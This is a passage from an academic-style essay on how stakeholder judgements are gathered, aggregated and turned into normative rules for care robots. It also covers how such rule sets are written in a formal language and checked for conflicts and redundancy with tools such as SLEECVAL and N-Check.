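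The groups differed on what should happen before the robot accepts a refusal, so a team that consulted only one of them would have written a different rule. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted the robot to encourage the resident first, but the residents did not ask for this. One caregiver also thought some residents should not walk back from therapy alone, because they cannot judge the danger and staff may be unable to find them afterwards.

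This is a much fuller account of elicitation than either York paper gives, but all the participants had ties to one nursing home. The researchers invited residents and bystanders after an information session, and a contact person at the home found everyone else, so people who dislike robots may have stayed away. No lawyers, ethicists or engineers took part as stakeholders. The results are values and tensions, which someone still has to turn into rules. A first attempt might have the robot encourage a resident who refuses therapy, unless they have already refused twice, in which case it accepts the refusal and tells the staff. The limit of two is a guess based on one therapist's remark that staff always try at least twice.

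Zhong and Schmiedel also summarise a study in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about a camera that detects falls in an older person's bathroom. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop as soon as the person asked, while the caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. The findings informed software that analyses the person's joint movements without storing the footage. The two groups reached similar decisions on a second dilemma, in which an older person ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine. The study suggests that the York team could collect real judgements on its medication case without much difficulty.

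In the ALMI project, prospective users and carers at the Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define the robot's tasks, which included helping with cooking and calling emergency support after a fall or in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues do not say how many people took part or what happened in the sessions. The idea of checking whether a fallen user assents to an emergency call came from published AI frameworks instead. A carer who had found people unconscious on the floor might have noticed sooner that some users would be unable to answer.

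### What people say and what they do

Open interviews are a good way to uncover the reasons behind stakeholders' preferences. One resident in the nursing-home study wanted to return from therapy alone because they didn't want to "burden" the robot too much. A questionnaire might have recorded this as a wish for independence, even though a short explanation that robots don't get tired could have changed the resident's answer.

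Scenarios make people choose between values that they would otherwise all endorse. Zhong and Schmiedel also describe focus groups in several countries in which Heather Draper and Tom Sorell gave older people and carers scenarios where values conflicted. Participants agreed that autonomy should come first, except where safety was at risk. The weakness of scenarios is that whoever writes them decides which facts matter. If a team used the York medication case unchanged as a scenario, participants would consider how critical and urgent the medicine is, but nothing would prompt them to ask whether the user has the capacity to refuse it.

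The choice of participants can matter as much as the scenario. In another study by Kim and colleagues, caregivers and care recipients listed ten ways care robots could benefit society, and experts from the care and robot industries then ranked them. Technological innovation ranked near the top and autonomy lower down. The two studies asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a team that let industry experts rank the benefits could adopt priorities that users don't share.

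A workshop with a working robot can bring out physical details that few people would think of in an interview. Residents in the nursing-home study wanted the robot to overtake them on the left, adjust its speed and give a signal as it passed. An engineer can turn these requests into rules almost word for word, which is rarely possible with a statement about dignity.

All these techniques mainly collect what people say, which may differ from what they do. In the nursing home, staff said that a resident's refusal should be final, but a therapist said that they always try at least twice to change the resident's mind. Both statements can be true, but a rule-writer needs to know where encouragement turns into pressure. The staff may be unable to explain this, because they learned from experience what works with each resident and never had to put it into words. The tree-harvesting experiments give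 a rough idea of how much a stated principle can depend on the speaker's position. Most people who chose to help the worst-off when they knew they had a poor field abandoned that principle once they imagined having a good one.

Townsend and colleagues are aware of the general problem, since they place the decision ladder in the tradition of *naturalistic decision-making*. Researchers in this tradition study experienced people under real conditions because laboratory studies had failed to capture how people actually decide. But in the interviews Townsend and colleagues propose, people would still be describing their decisions, and may make them sound more orderly than they were. A researcher could get closer to the actual decisions by following nurses on their medication rounds, with everyone's permission, noting what happens after each refusal and asking about it soon afterwards.

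When what people say differs from what they do, the team has to find out why before it decides which the rule should follow. A nurse may push harder than they think is right because the round is running late, in which case the rule should follow what they say. Or a nurse may say they respect every refusal, but come back ten minutes later and offer the tablet again with a cup of tea. Returning later like this might be a better rule than any of the four in the medication ladder.

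## Disagreement among stakeholders and the authority of what they decide

Suppose a care company holds a workshop on the curtain rule, and seven of the eight people present support the final version. Whether the stakeholders agree, whether the procedure was fair and whether the rule is right are separate questions. Even if all eight had agreed, that might have been only because nobody had invited the user who would have objected. A fair and careful meeting can also produce a bad rule. An engineer working alone might write a better one, although the people who had to live with it could reasonably complain that she never asked them.

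### What dialogue can settle

Townsend and colleagues (2022) argue that dialogue with stakeholders makes the resulting rules legitimate, but they do not expect it to end disagreement. Dialogue can show people that they disagree more deeply than they had supposed. For example, two carers who both want to protect privacy may discover that one is worried about the neighbours and the other about the robot's cameras. Dialogue should at least identify what people agree on, so that they can state their remaining disagreements more exactly. Nobody can know beforehand whether further discussion will resolve or sharpen these disagreements, and Townsend and colleagues do not count a lack of consensus as a failure.

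Legitimacy of this kind gives people who lost the argument a reason to put up with the rule, but no reason to think it correct. The paper also claims that the process "confers legitimacy on the output" without specifying what a process needs in order to do so. Three engineers and a hospital manager could discuss a rule for patients at length and in good faith, and the patients would still have little reason to feel bound by it.

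In their 2025 paper on medication, Townsend and colleagues map the choices people make without calling them correct, although they think a choice can be good or bad by standards independent of anyone's preferences.

But Townsend and colleagues do more than record stakeholders' choices. They ask stakeholders to act as reasonable and responsible people, to look for what seems best for everyone affected, and to reason from behind a veil of ignorance. A researcher who only wanted to know how nurses handle refusals would not give them these instructions. Townsend and colleagues want judgements that are fit to guide a robot, so they need to explain what makes them fit. The fact that stakeholders chose a rule would do little to justify a robot giving insulin to someone who is refusing it.

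### What people value and what is valuable

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits (2010), in *What Values in Design?*, raised this problem for value sensitive design, the approach behind the nursing-home study. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* explains that the approach defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Designers find out what those values are and then try to support them. Manders-Huits objects that this risks the *naturalistic fallacy*, by which she means inferring what ought to happen from what people think. (G. E. Moore coined the term for a narrower mistake.) She wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical starting point.

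Suppose 80% of relatives in a survey want the robot to report everything their parent says to it. The parent may still have a claim to a private conversation.

*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* also argues that value sensitive design can't justify the trade-offs designers make between values, and that it gives designers unearned moral authority by hiding their own voice. A rule-writing team could easily hide its own voice without meaning to, by interviewing 20 people, using the remarks that fit its plans and presenting the rule as what stakeholders wanted.

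People also value many things that are not moral values. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* cites morning tea and a walk in the woods, which some authors had listed as values. It recommends looking specifically for moral values, which override others, and treating the rest only as factors in a trade-off. This advice could lead a team to dismiss too much. Tea is not a moral value, but it is disrespectful for a robot to insist on dressing someone during their one quiet cup of the day.

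The founders of value sensitive design deliberately left out an ethical theory. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 37 studies, report that Batya Friedman and David Hendry considered moral discourse too "rife with disagreement" to commit to one theory. They thought the omission made the method adaptable. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for instance, combined it with the ethics of care to design healthcare robots. This is a good reason not to impose a theory on every designer, but it doesn't answer Manders-Huits's objection, because a designer who adds no theory still turns survey results directly into requirements.

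### Principles and considered judgements

The SLEEC process can better answer her because it starts from principles. A stakeholder's opinion can become a rule only if it can be defended as an application of a principle, such as autonomy or privacy. The relatives' wish to hear everything conflicts with the parent's autonomy and informational privacy, no matter how many relatives share it.

But the principles constrain stakeholders only loosely. The principles are unranked, so the relatives can present the same wish as a way to prevent harm, since a father who tells the robot about a fall may not tell his family. The principles also come from people. A committee's endorsement of privacy is another fact about what some people think, so Manders-Huits could raise the same objection to the principles themselves.

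A stronger reply is that both the principles and the opinions can be revised. In John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, people compare their principles with their *considered judgements*, the ones they make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. When the two conflict, people revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and they continue until the two fit together. Townsend and colleagues allow for this, since they expect people to revise some principles as they use them.

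Suppose a team starts from the principle that the robot should always follow the user's instructions about their own care:

1. A user who has slipped but is unhurt asks the robot not to tell her daughter. The team thinks the robot should keep quiet, which fits the principle.
2. Another user has hit his head, is becoming confused and tells the robot not to call anyone. The team thinks it should call for help, so it amends the principle to say that instructions lose their force when the user is confused.
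3. A user with dementia, confused on most afternoons, asks for the radio. Under the amended principle the robot could ignore her, which seems wrong. The team narrows the amendment to cases where the user is confused and also in danger of serious harm.

The team treats each moral judgement as evidence, which other judgements and principles can outweigh, much as a scientist treats an observation. It never argues that a rule is right because most people support it. Critics would answer that a moral judgement may depend only on the person's upbringing, whereas an observation normally depends on the thing observed. Umbrello (2018), in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, takes a middle position. He thinks moral intuitions are very useful for informing the design of a new technology but not enough to judge it by.

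The reply also assumes that people revise their views, and there is some evidence that they often don't. In her doctoral thesis, Bednar found that participants who analysed a technology remained optimistic about it and largely ignored their own critical arguments. Of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, only one reported repeating any phase of the design. A team that writes down its first thoughts and stops has not reached an equilibrium, even if nobody has noticed a conflict yet.

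### When majorities contradict themselves

Even if each person's judgements are careful and consistent, the team has to combine them. Suppose a user, his daughter and an engineer are deciding whether the robot should refuse to open the curtains while he is undressed. They agree that it should refuse if opening them would expose him and the exposure would outweigh his instruction, and that otherwise it should open them.

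| | Would opening expose the user? | Would exposure outweigh the instruction? | Should the robot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The engineer believes a hedge blocks the view, but would take exposure seriously if it happened. Each of the three people is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for refusing, and a majority also rejects the refusal.

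*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces this problem to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. Two out of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only one may find both. The defendant then wins if the court votes on liability directly, but loses if it votes on each issue and draws the conclusion from the results. In the same way, the robot opens the curtains if the team votes on the conclusion and refuses if the team votes on the reasons. A facilitator who knows which way people will probably vote could decide the outcome by choosing the procedure, so the team should choose the procedure before anyone states a view.

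List and Pettit also give an example in which a unanimous decision contradicts the majority views. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so two of the three accept each claim, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

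Such contradictions matter for SLEEC rules because, in the 2022 process, the team records how each rule affects the principles involved. If the team votes to open the curtains, it may still record that opening them exposes the user and that the exposure matters more than his instruction. Another team that relied on this record for a rule about the bathroom blind would probably write the opposite rule.

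### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Let P mean that opening the curtains exposes the user and Q that exposure outweighs the instruction. The robot should refuse exactly when P ∧ Q is true. A procedure for combining judgements takes everyone's views on P, Q, P ∧ Q and ¬(P ∧ Q), and produces a set of views for the group. It would be natural to want it to meet six conditions:

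| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every possible combination of individually rational views |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if people swap views with one another |
| Systematicity | The group's view on each proposition depends only on people's views on that proposition, and in the same way for all of them |
| Completeness | The group accepts either each proposition or its negation |
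| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts any proposition at issue that follows from others it accepts |

The theorem is that for a group of two or more people, no procedure can meet all six conditions.

The votes on the curtains prove this for three people. Two people accept P, two accept Q and two accept ¬(P ∧ Q). Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must either accept all three or reject all three, and both options break a condition. If it accepts them, P and Q imply P ∧ Q, which contradicts ¬(P ∧ Q). If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q, since it has rejected the negation. But P ∧ Q implies P, which the group has also rejected.

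The theorem applies to a show of hands, a two-thirds rule and any large-scale voting system that meets the first three conditions. Townsend and colleagues describe stakeholders negotiating trade-offs. Negotiation may avoid the contradiction, but only by giving up one of the conditions.

Systematicity is the most controversial of the first three, and a team can drop it by voting only on the reasons and deriving the rule from them. This suits the SLEEC process because the record will then support the rule. However, people have to agree on what counts as a reason. The user may be more certain that the robot should obey him than of any claim about exposure, and so reason from that conclusion back to the premises. Another drawback is that, in the workers' example, the procedure would commit the workers to a sacrifice they all oppose.

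Dropping anonymity means giving someone special authority. That would be hard to defend in a court where the judges are supposed to be equals, but it seems more reasonable here, because the robot would be refusing the user's requests about his own curtains and body. The case for his authority is weaker when the rule will apply to hundreds of other users or also affects the neighbours.

The team could also drop completeness and accept a proposition only if it has enough support. With *k* propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, the group avoids inconsistency by requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. The curtain case has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two-thirds, which means all three people in this group or at least nine in a group of 12. None of the propositions reaches it, so the team would have no view, but the robot would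 still have to do something when the user asked.

### What deliberation can do about it

Discussion might avoid the contradiction by changing the pattern of views, and the team would then not need a procedure that works for every pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identifies a pattern that is sufficient. In this pattern, people can be lined up in a single order so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of people is odd, majority voting then gives a consistent result, because the majority always agrees with the person in the middle.

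The three people in the example can't form such a line, because each is alone on one question and would therefore have to stand at one of the line's two ends. Only the daughter wants a refusal, only the user denies that exposure outweighs the instruction, and only the engineer denies that there would be any exposure.

But the engineer disagrees only about whether a hedge blocks the view through the window, and she can go outside and check. If people can see in, she will vote the same way as the daughter. The majority will then accept both reasons and the refusal, even though the user still disagrees. Discussion can therefore make a majority consistent without producing agreement, and it is most likely to help when the dispute is about a fact that someone can check.

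Discussion can also make a consistent group inconsistent. This would happen if all three had first wanted a refusal for both reasons, and the user and the engineer had then each changed their minds about a different reason. List and Pettit imagine their workers voting after "appropriate dialogue and deliberation", and cite work by Cass Sunstein as a reason to doubt that discussion brings people's views together. Even when it does, a consistent majority can be wrong. If the daughter and the engineer outvote the user, he may still be right that his instruction should have come first.

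### Whose judgements count

Townsend and colleagues hope that participation will reduce the harm autonomous agents do to vulnerable and marginalised people, who are often the hardest to include. Someone with moderate dementia may be unable to follow a rule with two exceptions, let alone compare it with a principle. This is a serious problem for relying on considered judgements, because the more reflection a team demands, the fewer of the robot's likely users can manage it.

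A daughter can speak for her mother, but she may describe what she wants for her mother rather than what her mother wants. In England and Wales, the law treats mental capacity as specific to the decision, so someone who can't manage her money may still be able to decide whether a machine dresses her. A team can also learn from the mother without asking her to assess a rule. It can ask her a simple question at a good time of day, offer a choice between two things she can see, or let her touch the gripper and watch whether she pulls away. Pulling away is evidence of distress, even though it isn't a considered judgement, and a team should need a strong reason to disregard it.

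Bystanders are also easy to overlook, in their case because they have no role in the robot's work. *About VSD*, a page on the value sensitive design website, calls them indirect stakeholders. The curtain rule affects a neighbour who would rather not see the user naked, but the 2022 analysis counts the exposure only as a loss to the user. A visiting plumber may also appear in the robot's video. The team can't know in advance which plumber will visit, but it could ask people who regularly work in other people's homes. Manders-Huits complained that value sensitive design offers no clear way to identify stakeholders, and Cociancig and Heuer found that the AI studies they reviewed still seldom explain how they identified stakeholders.

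### Power and token participation

Even people who attend a workshop may have little influence over the result. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists "Accounting for Power" first. Some of this power comes from people's roles. The company decides whom to invite, the facilitator writes the questions, the engineers say what is feasible, and somebody turns the notes into rules. Cociancig and Heuer cite an earlier review of 17 projects in which researchers usually relied on their own expertise, and rarely on stakeholders, for the technical part of the work.

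Manders-Huits and Zimmer suggested giving design teams a *values advocate*. *Ethics and Values in Design* describes the advocate as someone who identifies values and deliberately builds them into the product. This makes one person openly responsible for the ethical choices, but it also gives that person a great deal of influence. A resident who disagrees with the advocate may be no better off than before.

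A harsher criticism is that much participation is just for show. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Many design workshops probably offer no such assurance.

Defenders of workshops can reply that users would have even less influence if designers decided alone, and that people without power still provide useful information. The nursing-home residents who wanted the robot to overtake them on the left improved its design whether or not they had a vote. These are good reasons to hold workshops, but they don't show that a workshop makes the rules legitimate. If a company collects useful remarks and then does what it likes, it should describe the workshop as research on its users.

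To claim legitimacy, the company would have to give participants some control, such as the right to send a rule back. It could also publish each objection and explain what changed as a result, or why nothing did. If no objection has changed a rule after several workshops, the charge of tokenism is probably fair.

### The clothing rule

A sample rule in the 2022 paper shows why it matters who takes part. When the user's "cultural dress-preference type" is A and their "gender type" is B, the robot dresses them in item X, unless the user advises otherwise. The paper labels the rule cultural and social, and lists gains for cultural sensitivity, social requirements and autonomy, with no losses.

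The rule has a reasonable aim. A robot that left off a Sikh man's turban because nobody had mentioned it would treat him badly, and a default is useful for someone who can't easily say what they want. The rule makes most sense if someone sorts users into types and the robot infers their clothes from the type. "Dress-preference type" could also mean a preference that the user has stated, but then the robot wouldn't need the user's gender.

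Inferring what a person wants from the customs of her community will give the wrong answer for many people. Suppose the team consults the leaders of a cultural community, and they all say that women in the community cover their hair. Even if the leaders are sincere and the consultation was thorough, a robot that relies on their answer would offer a headscarf to a woman from that community who stopped covering her hair 40 years ago. The leaders' agreement is evidence of a custom, but it doesn't give them authority over what she wears.

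The exception lets her refuse, and Townsend and colleagues presumably count this as the gain for autonomy. But she has to raise the objection herself, and do so every morning if the robot doesn't remember. Objecting is hardest for the people who most need help, including someone with dementia who goes along with whatever happens, or a transgender user who would have to correct the robot in front of a carer. Elsewhere the paper uses consent as its proxy for autonomy, which would require the robot to ask before it starts, but this rule lets it go ahead as long as nobody objects.

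The rule is also hard to reconcile with another in the same table, which tells the robot to collect only the minimum of personal information. None of the capabilities listed in the paper detects a user's culture or gender, so someone would have to enter them. A record of cultural type may reveal a person's religion or ethnic origin, which EU data protection law gives special protection. The impact record should at least include a possible loss of privacy.

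A better rule would have the robot offer the clothes the user has chosen or usually wears, and ask if it doesn't know. If the user can't answer, it could follow wishes they recorded earlier or consult someone who knows them well. The robot would then include the turban in the routine because this man wears one. A single user who had been stereotyped for years might have suggested this rule within minutes.

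### When disagreement cancels a project

In the 2026 version of the process, Calinescu and colleagues would stop a project if the team can't reconcile its rules with the agent's capabilities or if stakeholders can't agree on the requirements. They call cancellation for either reason "a positive outcome" because it keeps an agent that could violate norms from being deployed and may show where regulators and engineers have more work to do.

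This would make participation more than token, since a workshop could stop a project. It also goes further than the 2022 paper, in which a team was expected to agree on a policy for conflicts it could not resolve. The two positions are compatible if a project is cancelled only when no policy is tolerable to both sides.

Calinescu and colleagues do not discuss who loses when a project is cancelled. The developer loses money, but the people who needed the robot may lose more. Townsend and colleagues intended the dressing robot to help people remain independent at home and to free carers for other work. Without it, someone might sit in their nightclothes until a carer arrives at eleven, or move into a care home earlier than they wanted to. If any one person's disagreement were enough to cancel the project, a neighbour who objected to the cameras could stop someone else from getting this help,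 while suffering none of these consequences.

Cancelling the robot also leaves existing care as it is, and human carers sometimes forget the curtains or rush people who want to dress themselves. A fair comparison is therefore between the disputed robot and the care its users would actually receive without it. The developer should not make this comparison alone, because a company that has already spent money on the robot has a motive to declare the disagreement resolved or to invite more agreeable people next time.

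The team can often cancel only part of the project. If the dispute is about curtains, it can disconnect the robot from them, but a user who can't reach the window will then have to wait for someone to come. If people object to emotion recognition, the team can leave it out and rewrite the rules that rely on it. A dispute over whether the robot may dress someone who can neither agree nor refuse is harder, because it concerns the robot's main job. Even then, the team could offer the robot only to people who can decide for themselves. Whoever arranges care for the others would have to find a person to help them dress.

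## Writing rules in a formal language and checking the set for faults

A team can check the curtain rule by writing out its four cases. This method doesn't work for a set of 30 rules with deadlines, because two rules may conflict only when one event follows another by a minute or so. Researchers at York and Toronto have developed a small formal language for SLEEC rules and software that searches a rule set for such faults.

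### The language

The York researchers designed the language with ethicists, lawyers and people from health and social care. Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, presented it together with a checking tool called SLEECVAL. A specification begins by defining the agent's events, whose names start with a capital letter, and its measures, whose names do not. The rules come next and use five main keywords:

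- *when* introduces the event that triggers the rule, with an optional condition on the measures.
- *then* introduces the response, which is an event that must happen or, with *not*, one that must not.
- *within* sets a time limit.
- *unless* introduces an exception, with or without a replacement response.
- *otherwise* introduces a fallback. For example, the dressing robot must check the user's health within 30 seconds, otherwise it must call support.

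The English version of the curtain rule has no time limits. With some invented ones, it looks like this:

```
when OpenCurtainsRequested then CurtainsOpened within 1 minute
unless userUndressed then not CurtainsOpened within 10 minutes
unless userHighlyDistressed then CurtainsOpened within 1 minute
```

The robot also has to explain its refusal. This takes a separate rule because a single response can't combine a ban with an action in the grammar from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024).

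They define what a rule means by reference to *traces*. A trace is a finite sequence of states, and state *i* records the set of events E*ᵢ* that happen, the value of every measure, and the time δ*ᵢ*. Suppose an event triggers a rule in state *i*. Then:

- "*e* within *t*" holds if *e* is in E*ⱼ* for some state *j* with δ*ᵢ* ≤ δ*ⱼ* ≤ δ*ᵢ* + *t*.
- "not *e* within *t*" holds if no state in that window contains *e*.
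- "A otherwise B" holds if A holds, or if A fails and B holds from the moment of failure.

A rule holds in a trace if its response holds whenever its trigger occurs while its condition is true. For a set of rules R, L(R) is the set of all traces in which every rule in R holds.

Under this definition, a rule's condition matters only when the trigger occurs. If a user asks the robot to open the curtains while dressed and takes their shirt off ten seconds later, the robot must still open the curtains within the minute. The team could add a rule against opening them once the user starts to undress, but that rule would conflict with the duty already in force.

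Before checking a rule, the software rewrites its exceptions as conditions. "A unless *p* then B" becomes two rules, one requiring A when *p* is false and the other requiring B when *p* is true. If a rule has several exceptions, the last one takes precedence, so the curtain rule becomes:

- On a request from a user who is dressed and not highly distressed, open the curtains within a minute.
- On a request from a user who is undressed and not highly distressed, do not open them for ten minutes.
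- On a request from a highly distressed user, open them within a minute.

These rules give the right result in all four cases. Unlike the version in default logic, they do not record that one reason defeated another.

An exception without a replacement response only removes a duty. If the second line of the rule ended at "userUndressed", the robot would not have to open the curtains for an undressed user, but it would still be allowed to.

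### Well-formedness issues

Conflict and redundancy depend only on the rules. To test for the other faults, the team also has to describe either something it wants to prevent (a *concern*, *c*) or something the agent must be able to do (a *purpose*, *p*). L(*c*) is the set of traces in which the concern occurs, and L(*p*) is the set in which the purpose is achieved.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
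|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | L(R without *r*) ⊆ L(R), so dropping rule *r* allows nothing new | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes" adds nothing to "open them within 20 minutes" |
| Vacuous conflict | No trace in L(R) triggers *r* | After a request, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes and must not open them for 40 |
| Situational conflict | Events that have broken no rule so far trigger *r*, and every continuation breaks a rule | The user undresses after asking for the curtains, and a further rule then bans opening them |
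| Insufficiency | L(R) ∩ L(*c*) ≠ ∅, so the agent can obey every rule and still cause the concern | The undress exception has no replacement response, so the robot may expose the user |
| Over-restriction | L(R) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅, so the agent cannot fulfil the purpose without breaking a rule | After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay for 30 |

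Redundancy is the mildest of these faults, and does no harm until someone changes one rule but not the other. Situational conflicts are harder to find by reading the rules, because each rule looks sensible on its own and the conflict depends on the order and timing of events.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate some of these faults with two rules for ALMI, the home-care robot. Its early rule about falls treated a lack of assent as a refusal, and they repair that rule in two ways.

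| Trigger | Main response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Person on the floor (original rule) | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |
| Person on the floor (repaired rule) | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person is responsive and does not assent, do not call for 1 minute |

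Suppose a user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. Under the original rule, the robot must not call before minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1, the robot has to call by minute 3, so it cannot follow both rules.

The paper gives the length of the ban as four minutes in the table of rules but three in the text. The rules in the example conflict either way, because even a three-minute ban lasts until the call is due. More generally, if the ban lasts *b* minutes and the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the robot cannot comply when *a* + 2 ≤ *b*.

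Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. An alarm that follows the fall then always leaves the robot at least a minute in which to call. But the alarm may also come first:

| Order of events | When the robot must call | Original ban | Repaired ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall and refusal at minute 0, alarm at minute 1 | Minutes 1 to 3 | Minutes 0 to 4: conflict | Minutes 0 to 1: no conflict |
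| Alarm at minute 0, fall and refusal at minute 1 | Minutes 0 to 2 | Minutes 1 to 5: conflict if the robot has not yet called | Minutes 1 to 2: conflict if the robot has not yet called |

In the second row, the robot has broken no rule by waiting a minute after the alarm, but once the user refuses help, it can no longer call in time. Shortening the ban further would not remove this conflict, because the user could fall just before the call is due. Feng and colleagues use the same pattern, in which a later ban blocks an earlier duty, as an example of a situational conflict.

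When Calinescu and colleagues describe how to build the repaired rules into the robot, they let a smoke alarm override the user's refusal. This is surely the right priority, since a fire endangers other people too. But neither rule includes it, so someone who read or checked only the rules would miss it. It would be better to add a condition to the fall rule's exception, so that the ban applies only if no smoke alarm is sounding. ALMI would need a new measure for this, because its smoke alarm is only an event.

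### What the shorter ban changed

The repair was meant to fix a contradiction about fires, but it also reduces the user's autonomy in every fall. The original rule required the robot to respect a refusal of help for four minutes. Now the robot may call after one minute, even if there is no fire and the user is still refusing.

Even four minutes was not much protection, since a competent adult's refusal does not normally expire. Whether to shorten the ban further is an ethical question that should go back to the stakeholders. The software won't flag the change by default, because a shorter ban creates no contradiction. It would flag it only if the team had recorded a concern, such as the robot calling within four minutes of a refusal when no alarm is sounding. The check would then report that the repaired rules were insufficient.

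The language cannot cancel a ban that has already started, but the robot could keep the longer protection by renewing a one-minute ban every minute while no alarm is sounding. This would need a timer event as well as the measure for the alarm. In a fire, the ban would then delay the call by at most a minute.

### Someone who cannot assent

The original fall rule bans the call for an unconscious user when it is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restriction, because getting help for an unresponsive person is part of ALMI's purpose. They say the rules leave no feasible trace in which the robot calls for such a person. That claim is too strong, because the robot could call at minute 5 without breaking any rule. The fault appears only if the team includes a deadline in the purpose, such as calling within four minutes.

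Their repair adds a measure, *userResponsive*, and applies the ban only when the user is responsive and does not assent. To check this, the robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to detect a response. If the user is unresponsive, the main rule now requires the robot to call within four minutes. That is still twice the time allowed after a smoke alarm, which seems long when the user may not be breathing.

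The rule also has a timing problem. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, both measures are evaluated at the instant the robot detects the fall, before it has asked the user anything. Engineers could have the robot ask first and signal the fall afterwards, but the four minutes would then start late. It would be cleaner to make the user's answer an event with its own rule, and to specify separately what the robot should do if no answer comes.

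### Checking rules in pairs

SLEECVAL and a later toolkit, SLEEC-TK, compare rules two at a time. They translate each rule into *tock-CSP*, a process algebra (a notation for describing what a system may do and in what order). An event called *tock* marks each passing unit of time. For each pair of rules that share an event or a measure, they build a process that does only what both rules allow. The program FDR4 then searches this process for a *deadlock*, a state in which nothing further can happen.

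For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, while another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. If an undressed user makes a request, FDR4 finds a deadlock after three tocks, each marking one second. The first rule then forbids a fourth second from passing with the curtains shut, and the second forbids opening them. To find redundancy, FDR4 checks whether one rule alone allows exactly the same behaviour as both together.

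Getir Yaman and colleagues tried this on two early rule sets. They found four conflicting pairs and two redundant ones among nine rules for the dressing robot, and one conflict and seven redundancies among seven rules for the firefighting drone.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules. The dressing robot's checks took just under 30 seconds, and the researchers expected a set of 100 to 200 rules to take no more than tens of minutes. Scaling their time by the number of pairs gives about one hour for 100 rules and four hours for 200, so they may be assuming that most rules in a large set have nothing in common. A team could run the check overnight under either estimate.

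A more serious limitation is that some faults involve three rules and can't be found by comparing the rules in pairs. Suppose a robot must signal immediately when a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule, that it must open them within 30 minutes of that request, is redundant because the first two together already guarantee this.

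### Checking the whole set

Feng and colleagues' method, N-Check, examines all the rules together. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, implements the method and translates each rule into a form of first-order logic that can refer to individual events and their times. In words, the 30-minute rule becomes "for every request *x* made while the user is not undressed, there is an opening *y* such that time(*x*) ≤ time(*y*) ≤ time(*x*) + 30."

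A solver then looks for a trace that satisfies a list of such formulas. The question depends on the fault:

- For redundancy, the tool asks for a trace that breaks rule *r* and obeys all the others. If there is none, *r* is redundant.
- For vacuous conflict, it asks for a trace that triggers *r* and obeys every rule. If there is none, *r* is in conflict.
- For insufficiency, it asks for a trace that obeys every rule and contains the concern. If the solver finds one, the team can read it as an example of what could go wrong.
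- For over-restriction, it asks for a trace that obeys every rule and fulfils the purpose. If there is none, the rules are too strict.

When no trace exists, the solver produces a proof, and the tool uses it to highlight the parts of the rules that cause the problem.

Situational conflicts are harder to detect, because the tool would have to show that every possible continuation breaks a rule. It instead checks for a simpler pattern, where existing bans cover all the time left for a required action. Any conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss others. Suppose the robot has to open the curtains by minute 5 but is banned from opening them until minute 4. The robot also has to start dressing the user between minutes 1 and 3, which will trigger a new four-minute ban on opening the curtains. Whenever it starts, the new ban will cover the last minute available for opening them. The tool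 misses this conflict at minute 0 because the new ban does not exist yet.

Feng and colleagues call these *transitive* conflicts and leave them to future work. They also say when the tool finds no faults, it produces a proof that there are none, but this proof can't rule out conflicts the tool doesn't look for.

The pairwise and whole-set methods can disagree about the same rules, although Calinescu and colleagues describe them as complementary. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' examples, a response without a time limit can happen at any time. In Feng and colleagues' definition, a missing limit means zero, so the response must happen at once. Given the rules "finish dressing" and "finish dressing within 2 minutes", SLEECVAL finds the first redundant, but under Feng and colleagues' definition the second is redundant. A team that uses both methods should therefore give every response an explicit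 limit.

### Translating the rules into classical logic

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into ordinary propositional logic, which has no representation of time. They start with "unless", reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she will miss it if she is in Rome, but one can add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely. They use "in which case" to state what happens when B is true.

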